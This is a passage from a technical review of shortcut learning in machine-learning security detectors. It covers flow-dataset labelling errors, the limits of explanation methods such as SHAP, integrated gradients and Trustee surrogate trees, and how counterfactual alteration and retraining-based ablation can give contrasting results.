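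When attack classes overlap, holding one back does not properly test whether a detector can recognise a new attack. Singla and colleagues proposed a way to adapt a detector to a rarely seen attack with only 100 examples, and tested it on UNSW-NB15. When Flood and colleagues repeated the test with the "exploits" class, the method was 88.0% accurate, compared with 82% for an ordinary neural network. They then removed flows that occurred in several attack classes, along with suspiciously strong features such as the TTL. The method's accuracy fell to 83.5%, while an ordinary network with longer training reached 84.4%. Part of the method's apparent ability to recognise a new attack had come from flows that also appeared in other attack classes.

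### Broken flow records and wrong labels

Some of the variety that these datasets do have comes from mistakes in how software groups packets into flow records. If the software ends a record at the first packet that signals the end of a connection, the last few packets become a second, tiny flow. If the connection was an attack, that second flow is also labelled as an attack, although it contains only the packets that finish closing the connection.

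*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) reports errors in attack execution, feature calculation, documentation and labelling in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (2022) reports more labelling errors and cautions that faulty packet capture can change the features of the resulting flows. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Flood and colleagues found that whole stages of the infiltration attack were labelled "benign" and that the attack class contained duplicated benign flows.

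Detectors often do better after such errors are corrected. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) recalculated the flows of CIC-IDS2017 from the original recordings with a new tool, and every algorithm it tested improved significantly. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) compared original datasets with versions whose flows came from another tool, HERA. Random forests, XGBoost and two other kinds of model were consistently more accurate on the HERA versions.

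The 2025 study takes this as a sign of better generalisation, but higher accuracy alone does not support that, because new flow records leave the scripted attacks just as uniform. Correction can even make the lack of variety more obvious. Most of the errors that LUCID and the three-feature forest made were failed connection attempts. When Flood and colleagues removed these, the forest's accuracy rose from 99.7% to 100%. The last 0.3% came mostly from faulty data, although a score just below 100% can look like a sophisticated detector nearly solving a hard problem.

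But correcting the data does not always raise the score. CADE is a system for detecting types of attack that were missing from its training data. Its evaluation on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 kept the timestamp as a feature, even though each attack happened within a short period. Flood and colleagues repeated the evaluation on the original and corrected data, with and without the timestamp. The table shows CADE's F1 for each attack when that attack was left out of training.

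| Unseen attack | Original, with timestamp | Corrected, with timestamp | Original, without timestamp | Corrected, without timestamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.497 | 0.121 | 0.000 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.054 | 0.996 |

CADE's performance on SSH password guessing dropped severely in every setup except the original one. Flood and colleagues write this about performance in general, but CADE scored above 0.99 on Hulk and infiltration in the corrected data, even without the timestamp.

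The infiltration row suggests that the timestamp had been hiding the labelling errors. CADE could use the attack times to reproduce the wrong labels along with the right ones. Once the timestamp was removed, it had to separate the flows by their traffic, which was nearly impossible while many of them were mislabelled. A researcher who removed the timestamp without correcting the labels would have concluded that CADE could not detect infiltration.

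## What can explanation methods show about a detector, and when do they mislead?

A reader can spot the timestamp in the list of features used in CADE's evaluation. A feature list is less useful for nPrintML's 4,480 header bits, and useless for a network that takes raw bytes. Explanation methods instead start from the trained detector and estimate which parts of its input it used. Attribution methods divide credit for one prediction among the features of a single file or flow. Surrogate methods build a simple model that copies the detector's outputs and is small enough for a person to read.

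### Weights and gradients

A linear model such as DREBIN's needs no separate explanation method, since feature i contributes exactly wᵢxᵢ to the score. The weights alone can be misleading when features have different units, because a file size measured in bytes gets a weight about a thousand times smaller than the same size measured in kilobytes.

A neural network has no single weight for each feature. Its gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, gives the effect of a tiny change in feature i, but this can be close to zero when the network is already certain. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", to the actual input x:

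rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

In practice, software takes a fixed number of steps along the path, averages the gradients at those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) used 64 steps for most of its detectors. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), and for a linear model, the attribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

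Because the method explains a difference from the baseline, changing the baseline can change the attributions. The rule "no marker means malware" from the earlier example can be written as f = 1 − x, where x is 1 if the file has the marker and 0 if it doesn't. For a file without the marker, an all-zero baseline gives the marker an attribution of 0, because the baseline lacks it too, even though the missing marker is the only reason for the verdict. A baseline that has the marker gives (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. An analyst who keeps the all-zero baseline can still find this rule by explaining benign files, where the marker's attribution is −1.

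Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output score among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. The total stays the same at every layer.

### Shapley values and the missing features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Here the players are the d features and the payout is the prediction. Let v(S) be the detector's expected output when only the features in the set S are available. The value of feature i is

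φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. If somebody revealed the features one at a time in random order, φᵢ would be the average change in the output at the moment feature i appeared. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so SHAP, the most widely used version, comes with faster ways to calculate or estimate the values.

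Most detectors need a value for every feature, so SHAP has to fill in the features it hides. Interventional SHAP uses values from other files, regardless of the revealed features. Conditional SHAP averages only over files that match the revealed features. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) that both methods cause problems with PE files.

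An example with two identical features illustrates the difference. Suppose a detector uses only feature A, and feature B is an exact copy of A. The detector's average output is 0.5, and its output for the file in question is 0.9.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with neither feature revealed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only A revealed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output with only B revealed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
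| Output with both revealed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value of B | 0.2 | 0 |

The conditional rule splits the credit between A and B because B reveals A, even though the detector never reads B. Mohseni and colleagues prove that m such copies each get 1/m of the credit. If ten copies shared a credit of 0.4, each would get 0.04 and rank below a harmless feature worth 0.05. A shortcut can therefore be missing from a top-ten list because it leaves many traces. Adding up the values of related features before ranking them helps, provided the analyst knows which features are related.

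The interventional rule gives the correct result here, but it does so by running the detector on inputs in which A and B differ, and no such file exists. With real PE features, it can combine one program's headers with another's imports. The detector's outputs on these hybrids still show how the detector behaves, so this seems the better rule for finding out whether it uses a suspected artifact. But the detector never trained on anything like them, and its outputs may be a poor guide to how it classifies real files.

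A feature's conditional Shapley value can change sign between datasets even when the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector receives a file's entropy and whether it is signed, but uses only entropy. Its malware score is 0.9 for packed files and 0.1 for others, and half the files are packed. If 80% of the signed files are packed, their average score is 0.74, and the signature's value for a signed file is ½ × (0.74 − 0.50) = 0.12. In another dataset, where half the files are still packed but only 20% of the signed ones are, the value is −0.12. An analyst could wrongly conclude that a signature raises the detector's score in the first dataset and lowers it in the second.

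Mohseni and colleagues also tested the dilution on EMBER's 2018 edition. They kept strong LightGBM and XGBoost detectors fixed and added redundant features. Credit shifted, at close to the predicted rate of 1/m, away from the features the detectors used, while the detectors' performance did not change. The added features were artificial copies, but real PE features overlap only partly, so their credit probably spreads less evenly, which would make the dilution harder to correct.

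Linear models have a similar problem. If features A and B are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the score, and the usual penalty on large weights splits that sum equally. The split is accurate here because the model does use both features.

### How Trustee builds its trees

A surrogate tree describes the detector's behaviour on a whole dataset. Trustee, the tool behind the nPrintML, Heartbleed and Kitsune results, needs only the detector's answers and a set of inputs, normally the training data. Jacobs and colleagues describe the following procedure:

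1. Trustee has the detector classify every example and uses its answers in place of the true labels.
2. It draws a random sample, 30% of the data by default, divides it into a training part and a test part, and fits a decision tree to the training part.
3. It finds the test examples on which the tree and the detector disagree and adds them to the data again, with the detector's answers, so that later samples contain more of them.
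4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, 50 times by default, and keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. It prunes that tree to the k branches that classify the most examples. The default is ten.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, ten times by default, compares the pruned trees in pairs, and outputs the one with the highest mean agreement with the others.

Fidelity here is the tree's F1 score when the detector's answers are treated as the correct labels. For numerical outputs such as Kitsune's anomaly score, Trustee uses R², the share of the variation in the detector's output that the tree reproduces. A pruned tree is easier to read but loses some fidelity. The fidelity of Kitsune's tree fell from 0.99 to 0.94 when it was pruned to three branches.

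The sixth step deals with unlucky samples. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on the Heartbleed forest without this step, the trees usually agreed with one another, but in a few runs the mean agreement was only about 80%. Agreement here means making the same decisions, which two trees can do using different features.

Pruning the branches with the fewest examples can also remove the rule for a rare attack, although Jacobs and colleagues argue that these branches mostly reflect overfitting. The balance of classes matters because of this risk. The Heartbleed rule, for example, came first in its tree after the researchers had balanced the forest's training data.

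A small tree is a reason to examine a detector more closely, but it does not prove that the detector learned a shortcut, since some problems are easy. An expert still has to decide what a rule about byte 49 or a TTL bit means. Jacobs and colleagues add that a clean result does not prove that a detector is trustworthy.

No detector seems to have had a clean result so far. In the 2025 editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, which was not peer reviewed, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues report on nine networking models from eight papers whose results they could reproduce. All nine had F1 scores close to 1, but the team judged none of them credible and traced every failure to the training data. Several of them developed Trustee, and they chose the papers informally. The result would be more informative if they had also applied the procedure to a detector known to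 be sound, because a test that every model fails may be too strict.

### From scores to an audit: VulDeePecker

A single attribution describes one input, so to audit a detector, researchers calculate attributions for many inputs, rank the features by how often they score near the top, and work out what each one represents. Arp and colleagues did this with VulDeePecker, a recurrent neural network that looks for security flaws in C and C++ code. They used 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled vulnerable, and focused on errors in handling buffers, the blocks of memory that a program reserves for data.

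VulDeePecker replaces names and numbers in the code with generic tokens and cuts each snippet to 50 tokens before classifying it. For example, the statement that reserves "10+1" characters becomes one that reserves "INT0 + INT1".

Arp and colleagues calculated LRP scores for the whole training set, took the ten highest-scoring tokens in each snippet, and counted how often each token appeared in these lists.

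| Token | Share of top-ten lists |
| --- | --- |
| INT1 (a number) | 70.8% |
| Opening round bracket | 61.1% |
| Asterisk | 47.2% |
| INT2 (a number) | 45.7% |
| INT0 (a number) | 38.8% |
| char | 38.8% |
| Closing square bracket | 32.1% |
| Plus sign | 31.1% |
| VAR0 (a variable) | 28.7% |
| Comma | 26.0% |

Brackets and commas occur in nearly all code, safe or not. The number tokens often stand for buffer sizes, and some sizes occurred almost only in safe code. Arp and colleagues conclude that VulDeePecker relies on combinations of artifacts.

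The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because common tokens have more chances to enter a list. The example snippet that Arp and colleagues print has four opening round brackets. In a 50-token snippet with four, ten tokens picked at random would include at least one of them about 60% of the time, almost exactly the bracket's share in the table. The asterisk's share is more surprising, because it occurs only once in the example. That would put it in 20% of random lists, but it was in 47.2% of the real ones. One snippet can't represent the whole dataset, but a fair ranking would require dividing each token's count by its expected count.

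The network also can't have learned that a buffer of size 32 is safe, since it never receives the number 32. It can learn only where numbers occur and which ones are equal. This is a more serious fault than a shortcut based on particular sizes. Arp and colleagues point out that, after the replacement, no one can tell how large some buffers are or whether the data fit into them. Those snippets lack the information needed to classify them correctly, so a high score on them must come from something else.

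Arp and colleagues then trained a linear model on runs of three consecutive tokens. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it had a recall of 0.963, against 0.818 for VulDeePecker, with about one eighteenth as many parameters. An automatically assembled combination of standard models reached 0.894. As with the boxplot and Kitsune, this shows that a model can solve the dataset without following the logic of the code, but it doesn't show how the network solved it. Arp and colleagues think that VulDeePecker probably also combines individual tokens. The linear model's weights would have been easier to audit than the network's.

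### Later vulnerability detectors

Newer detectors and datasets have similar problems. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 on the BigVul dataset, where the best published detector had 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, where the best had 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, compared with 0.48 for the best detector, so that dataset may contain fewer exploitable correlations.

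Detectors score much lower on stricter data. *Security Is Relative* (2026) notes that some models' F1 fell from above 0.60 to below 0.05 on PrimeVul, a benchmark designed to avoid leaked test data and wrong labels. Both problems can inflate a score even when a model uses no shortcut, so the drop doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts. *It Only Gets Worse* (2025) tested seven detectors on real-world vulnerabilities and found limited precision and recall.

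In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether detectors respond to the flaw itself. They wrote rules that locate ten common kinds of flaw in code from SARD, a large public collection, and then edited the code. Some edits removed the flaw, for example by reserving enough memory, and others left it in place. On average, five detectors still predicted "vulnerable" after about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw.

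Edits that preserved the flaw changed only about 2% of the predictions. This doesn't show robustness on its own, because a detector that ignored the flaw would pass the same test. The detectors changed their answer about eight times as often when the flaw was removed, but they still missed most of the repairs. Das and colleagues also added harmless code, such as a print statement or a condition that can never be true, which lowered recall by up to 29% in the detectors that analyse a program as a graph.

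A detector can also flag a vulnerable function for the wrong reason. *UntrustVul* (2025) describes a function that opens a file without checking whether an attacker has redirected it elsewhere. The model correctly flags the function but highlights other lines, so a programmer who trusted the highlighting could change the wrong code. *UntrustVul* looks for such alerts by checking whether the highlighted lines resemble known flaws or affect lines that do. This check therefore depends on the highlighting accurately showing which lines the model relied on.

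### How well do the methods agree?

Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on VulDeePecker and three malware detectors. Two of the malware detectors detect malicious Android apps, one from DREBIN's features and the other, called DAMD, from raw instructions. The third detects malicious PDFs. The methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, SHAP, LIME and LEMNA. LIME makes random changes to an input and fits a linear model to the detector's outputs. LEMNA, which its developers designed for security, fits a mixture of linear models.

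The comparison used six criteria:

- **Descriptive accuracy:** how quickly the detector's score for its original verdict falls when the researchers remove the highest-ranked features.
- **Sparsity:** how many features have attributions close to zero, since an analyst can examine only a few.
- **Completeness:** whether the method gives a usable explanation for every input.
- **Stability:** how much the top features overlap when the method runs again on the same input.
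- **Efficiency:** how long an explanation takes.
- **Robustness:** whether an attacker can change the explanation separately from the prediction.

The table gives averages over the four detectors. The second column is the area under the curve of falling scores, so lower values are better. Higher values are better for sparsity and stability.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy (area) | Sparsity | Stability | Seconds per input |
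| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Integrated gradients and LRP performed best, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them when the analyst can access the network's parameters. Otherwise, they suggest LIME.

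The stability results are the most worrying for anyone who audits a detector with LIME, LEMNA or SHAP, which all depend on random changes to the input. On each of the four detectors, fewer than half of the top features stayed the same between runs. For DAMD, whose inputs can have about half a million instructions, the overlap was 4% for LIME and under 1% for SHAP. LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies of each input, which is very few for inputs of that size, and more copies would probably have helped.

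A stability of 1.000 shows only that a method without randomness repeats its answer, which it would also do if the answer were wrong. The descriptive accuracy of integrated gradients may also make the method look slightly better than it is. For two of the detectors, the researchers removed features by setting them to zero. If the baseline was also all zeros, as is usual, the test measured almost the same change that the method used to calculate its scores.

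Explanation methods that rely on random changes work especially poorly on benign files. They need some of the altered copies to get the opposite verdict, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For the detector with DREBIN's features, only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their copies switch verdict, and the methods returned empty or meaningless explanations for most of the others. This is a serious problem when searching for shortcuts, because many shortcuts, like the address of Google Play, are signs of a benign file.

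None of the six explanation methods was robust. Researchers have built models that detect the altered copies of inputs used by LIME and SHAP and return innocuous outputs for them, while treating real inputs differently. A dishonest vendor could hide a known bias this way, but the attack requires control over the detector's outputs.

The methods also differed considerably in the features they ranked highest, and Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the methods are not interchangeable. For VulDeePecker, all six produced different top-ten lists. On one snippet, integrated gradients marked the call that fills the source buffer as evidence for VulDeePecker's alarm, while LIME marked it as evidence against.

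The better methods led to useful findings. The PDF detector relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious documents and 6% of the benign ones, but it also used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document. The detector with DREBIN's features treated a touchscreen requirement, a launcher entry and internet permission as signs of a benign app, although malware often has them too. For malicious apps, its main features included permission to send text messages, which fits malware that secretly texts premium numbers. The instructions DAMD relied on most for one malware family came from the code that intercepts messages and calls. Explanations can therefore give reasons to trust a detector as well as reveal its flaws, though a plausible feature such as getDeviceId can still reflect the age of the apps.

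In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025), Arreche and Abdallah applied the six criteria to neural networks trained on three intrusion datasets, including CIC-IDS2017. They tested integrated gradients, LRP and the related method DeepLift, and reported high robustness and completeness. Their robustness test adapted an attack that other researchers had designed against LIME and SHAP. The attack works by recognising randomly altered inputs, which the three tested methods don't use, so passing the test is little evidence of robustness to attacks aimed at gradients. The result may therefore not contradict the earlier finding on robustness.

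Arreche and Abdallah describe a different test of descriptive accuracy that leaves out the top features during training as well as testing. A retrained network can replace a missing feature with a similar one, so its accuracy may hardly change even if the explanation was right about the original network.

These comparisons check whether explanations are consistent, concise and connected to the score, but the researchers never knew beforehand which features the detector used. To address this, researchers could plant an artifact in the training data, confirm that the detector depends on it, and then count how often each explanation method ranks it first.

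### A faithful copy can use other features

A surrogate's fidelity is similarly limited because it measures agreement with the detector only on the data used to compare them. The Heartbleed tree matched its forest on the original flows, but its top rule did not indicate that the forest would miss the new attacks.

Warnecke and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the answers of two of their detectors, then compared the ten features that LRP ranked most important for each copy and its original. The two lists overlapped by about 70% for the detector that uses DREBIN's features and 55% for the PDF detector.

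A simpler model can match all of a detector's answers in a test and still leave out much of what the detector has learned. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a decision tree with three splits from a classifier of VPN traffic, and the tree matched all of the classifier's answers in the test. When they altered the three bytes that the tree used, the classifier was as accurate as before.

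## What happens when the suspected feature is removed or altered?

An explanation method identifies a suspected feature, such as a header field or a piece of text. Researchers can then test whether a detector depends on that feature by changing it and measuring the effect on the predictions. There are two ways to do this, and their results can look contradictory.

In a counterfactual manipulation, researchers keep the trained detector and change only the suspected artifact in the test inputs, so the labels remain correct. If the score falls, that detector relied on the artifact. In an ablation, they remove the feature from both the training and test data and train a new detector. If the score hardly falls, the remaining features can predict the label nearly as well.

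Let f be the original detector, f′ the retrained one, T the original test set and T′ the test set without the suspected feature. If S is the score, the two tests measure

loss from altering = S(f, T) − S(f, T′),

loss from retraining = S(f, T) − S(f′, T′).

### Unused code in a programming contest

Arp and colleagues ran both tests on classifiers that identify who wrote a piece of code from habits of layout and syntax. Their data came from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a contest in which 204 programmers each solved the same eight problems in C++, giving 1,632 files. Since everyone solved the same problems, a classifier can't recognise authors by subject matter. But contestants work under time pressure, and most paste a personal template into every file, including functions that the solution never calls.

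The researchers wrote a tool that deletes unused code and applied it to two published attribution methods. When they cleaned only the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both methods. When they also cleaned the training files and retrained, accuracy fell by 6% for one method and 7% for the other.

The original classifiers had therefore relied heavily on the templates, although other features were nearly as useful for identifying authors. A researcher who had only retrained the classifiers would have concluded that the templates hardly mattered, while one who had only cleaned the test files might have concluded that the methods needed them to recognise authors.

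The 48% may somewhat overstate the classifiers' reliance on templates. Deleting code also shortens a file and changes any average calculated over it, so the classifiers received files unlike those they had trained on. Swapping templates between authors would be a more specific test. If a classifier then named the template's owner instead of the solution's author, the shorter file could not be the reason.

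### Three bytes in a VPN detector

The VPN classifier from the previous section is a harder case because altering the suspected bytes had no effect. A VPN carries a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another server. The classifier is a neural network that uses the first 784 bytes of a recorded session to predict whether the session used a VPN. Its published precision and recall were at least 99.9%.

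Jacobs and colleagues examined the recordings to understand how a tree that used only three bytes could match all of the network's answers. Each sample starts with 40 bytes of information about the recording. An Ethernet header always comes next in the non-VPN samples, but about 90% of the VPN samples go straight to the IP header. The same byte position therefore holds different information in the two classes.

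| Byte | In most VPN samples | In non-VPN samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 43 | Part of the packet's total length | Fourth byte of the receiver's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of the fragment offset | Second byte of the sender's hardware address |
| 49 | Protocol number: 6 for TCP, 17 for UDP | Fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |

(The paper gives the two meanings of byte 47 the other way round, which does not fit the layout it describes.)

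The tree first checks whether byte 49 is 17 or less. This is true of nearly all the VPN samples because they use TCP or UDP. In the non-VPN samples, byte 49 is part of the machine's address, and most of the machines happened to have a larger number there, though one had 13 and another had 2. The tree uses the other two bytes to correct the remaining errors.

Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble those of random non-VPN samples. If the network had followed the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. But its F1 score stayed at 0.955, and fell only when they altered whole ranges of bytes.

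| Altered bytes | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 | Implied recall on VPN traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 90% |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 90% |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 69% |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 | 46% |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 | Under 1% |

The last column is a reconstruction based on the assumptions that 55% of the test set is non-VPN traffic and that the network misclassifies only VPN samples. These assumptions reproduce the published averages to within about 0.001. Jacobs and colleagues compare the result in the last row to flipping a fair coin, but if the reconstruction is right, the network was labeling nearly everything non-VPN rather than guessing.

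### Why the first alteration had no effect

A missing Ethernet header shifts everything after it by 14 bytes, so it leaves traces throughout the input, and the network can combine many of them.

Suppose two classes are equally common, three bytes each identify the class perfectly, and a detector takes a majority vote among the bytes. If a researcher replaces one byte's vote with a random one, the other two still agree and accuracy stays at 100%. Testing the bytes one at a time would therefore make each look irrelevant, although the detector uses nothing else. Accuracy falls to 75% with two random votes and to 50% with three. But a detector retrained with only one of the three bytes would still be 100% accurate.

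The VPN results fit this pattern of redundant cues, but the wider alterations have two other possible effects. They may produce inputs that no computer would send. Jacobs and colleagues advise that altered data should remain realistic and that the model ought to be able to handle it. Random bytes across a header do not meet that standard, since the stated length no longer matches the packet and the addresses and protocol may be nonsense. (Their Heartbleed and Mirai tests, which changed the closing of connections and the spacing of packets, avoided this problem.)

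Altering many bytes at once can also erase real signal. In a VPN sample without an Ethernet header, the first 128 bytes normally include the 20-byte IP header and, if the session uses UDP, an 8-byte UDP header. Another 60 of those bytes are the start of the packet's contents, which may include markings that the VPN software writes. A detector that learned to recognise those markings would also fail the last test, so the fall to 0.398 is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks.

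A better test would target the suspected cause by inserting a plausible Ethernet header into the VPN samples that lack one. This would leave the packets intact and give both classes the same layout. If recall on VPN traffic then collapsed, the best explanation would be that the network had relied on the missing header. The reverse test would remove the header from non-VPN samples and check whether the network then classifies them as VPN traffic.

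### When retraining hides the loss

In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) used the same recordings to identify applications such as Skype and Netflix. They trained a neural network on the first 600 bytes of each packet, starting at the IP header, with the IP addresses masked. They then masked more fields in the test packets, and finally retrained with all of those fields masked.

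| Masked in training | Masked in testing | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IP addresses | IP addresses | 93.62% |
| IP addresses | IP addresses, TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 87.94% |
| IP addresses | All of these, plus ports | 50.21% |
| All of these, plus ports | All of these, plus ports | 91.12% |

(The table's caption says that they masked the ports before the sequence numbers, so the second row may show the effect of the ports. The other rows do not depend on the order.)

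Altering the suspected features lowered performance by 43 points, while retraining lowered it by only 2.5, much like the authorship result. A separate model given only the two port numbers and the sequence number was 93.28% accurate. Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that shortcuts account for much of the performance.

It is harder to explain how the retrained network reached 91.12%. It may have learned real differences between applications, but *SoK* (2025), a review of encrypted traffic classifiers, describes several other fields that can identify a session. The IP identification number starts at a random value and rises with each packet, so its leading digits stay nearly constant within a session. The leading bits of TCP timestamps also stay nearly constant. If packets from one session appear in both the training and the test set, a network can recognise the session and repeat its label.

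The new detector could also have used the contents of the packets. *SoK* found that 98.9% of the sessions in this dataset did not use TLS, DTLS or QUIC, the encryption protocols it searched for. Some of those sessions may have been encrypted in another way, but many were probably readable. A high score after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the detector is free of shortcuts.

### The replacement value affects the score

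Researchers must also choose a replacement for the suspected feature. Wang and colleagues compared zeros, random values, and differences between neighbouring packets. They kept random addresses and ports consistent within a session. The differences preserve useful information, since the change in a TCP sequence number reflects how much data the sender transmitted.

On the same VPN recordings, a pre-trained network called NetMamba was 88.5% accurate with all fields intact. Accuracy fell to 83.1% when the addresses and ports were replaced with zeros, and to 78.2% when they were replaced with random values. Both replacements hide the original values, so the further drop of about five points with random values is probably due to the noise they add rather than greater reliance on the fields.

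The effect also depends on the model. On another VPN dataset, SurfsharkVPN, zeroing the sequence and acknowledgement numbers cut NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7%, while a decision tree's accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 95.2%.

Some removals raised accuracy, which Wang and colleagues had not expected. Zeroing the server name raised NetMamba's accuracy on SurfsharkVPN by 1.6 points. But each of the dataset's three test sets had about 150 flows, so the gain amounts to two or three flows per test and could easily be chance.

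### Staged removal on UNSW-NB15

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* combines a search for suspicious features with a staged ablation. It uses two datasets in the same standard flow-record format, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 (converted from UNSW-NB15) and NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2. The researchers took 50,000 benign and 50,000 attack flows from each and removed the ports and a DNS identifier at the start.

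They then tested the remaining features one at a time, using a single threshold on each to separate attacks from benign traffic. They marked a feature for closer inspection if its F1 on held-out flows was above 0.90. (With balanced classes, labeling every flow an attack gives an F1 of 0.67.) This identified the TTL features, four packet-length features, and a smaller group with the server's TCP flags and the maximum TCP window sizes.

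Real attack behaviour can also produce a high score, so the researchers removed the groups in stages, retrained XGBoost on the UNSW data each time, and tested it on both networks.

| Removed | Features left | F1, same network | F1, other network | Attacks missed, other network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTL | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.0488 | 96.6% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.0282 | 98.5% |
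| All three groups | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.8116 | 12.9% |

The score on the original network barely changed, so no one could have told from it that the first two detectors would miss nearly every attack on the other network. The paper concludes that the misleading signal is spread across the features rather than confined to a few of them. It suggests that packet lengths also carried some useful information, which would explain why removing them made the result slightly worse.

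The design can't rule out the simpler explanation that the last three features caused most of the failure by themselves. To test this, the researchers would need a version that removes only the TCP flags and window sizes. They also don't report the result with all 38 features, so the effect of removing the TTL is unknown. Without a control that removes nine random features, we can't tell how unusual the recovery is.

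The researchers chose the final 29 features because they gave the best score on the second network, so that score, 0.81, is not an independent estimate of performance on a new network. An independent estimate would require a third dataset that played no part in the choice. Still, the jump from 0.03 to 0.81 is too large to dismiss as lucky selection among three options.

### An audit of an IoT dataset

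The second study, *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, kept whole recording sessions apart. It examined CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of 3.6 million flows, most of them from 126 recordings. Excluding ARP spoofing, one machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows, and the dataset's builders recorded each type of attack in its own period.

The researchers put 80% of the recordings for each attack type in the training set and the rest in the test set, so that no recording contributed to both. They made three random splits this way and trained four kinds of model on four sets of features. Each score below is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign traffic, in percent, with the standard deviation over the three splits.

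| Model | All 75 features | Without addresses (69) | Flow behaviour only (55) | Behaviour and timestamps (61) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM | 88.4 ± 6.4 | 88.1 ± 6.5 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 99.3 ± 0.4 |
| Random forest | 89.1 ± 6.5 | 89.1 ± 6.5 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 97.4 ± 1.2 |
| Neural network | 88.7 ± 6.4 | 88.7 ± 6.4 | 92.6 ± 8.2 | 84.1 ± 13.0 |
| Linear model | 89.9 ± 6.4 | 89.3 ± 6.5 | 90.6 ± 7.0 | 90.6 ± 7.0 |

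"All" here excludes the timestamps, which the researchers added separately. Removing the addresses changed almost nothing. Removing the ports and application details as well raised every average score, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had overfitted to those fields. But the gains are at most about four points, while the scores typically vary by six to eight points between splits. Comparing the scores within each split could make the gains more convincing, but the paper reports only averages.

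With timestamps included, LightGBM could learn when each attack took place, and its score rose to 99.3%. The linear model did not improve, because it gives time a single weight and cannot pick out separate attack periods. A feature can therefore be a strong shortcut for one kind of model and useless to another.

The neural network's lower score with timestamps probably comes from one bad run. Its recall on denial-of-service attacks averaged 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 47.6 points. Two runs near 100% and one near 18% would produce those figures.

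Average scores can also hide a complete loss of detection for one attack type. LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network each detected 27.8% of DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through DNS lookups. With only behavioural features, they detected none. The paper says that the models had memorised the attacker's IP address, but the comparison removes addresses, ports and application details together. The paper doesn't report recall on beaconing with only the addresses removed, so any of these fields could be responsible.

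The published counts do not support the address explanation either. Outside the ARP spoofing category, 3,436 attack flows came from machines other than the main attacker, so all 1,611 beaconing flows in the dataset could have come from those machines. The removed fields may also have contained legitimate evidence, since the contents or destination of a DNS lookup can matter. A fall to zero shows only that the detector needed something in the removed group, which may not have been an artifact.

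### A procedure with controls

The following steps combine the two tests and address the weaknesses described above.

1. **Write down the suspected artifact and the expected effect.** For example, "if the network recognises the missing Ethernet header, adding one will make it call VPN traffic non-VPN". Keep related flows, such as those from one recording, on the same side of the train-test split.
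2. **Alter the artifact without retraining, and keep the input valid.** After changing a TTL, recalculate the IP header checksum. After changing a compile timestamp, run the program to confirm that it still works. In a signed program, the change also breaks the signature, so use unsigned files or test a broken signature separately.
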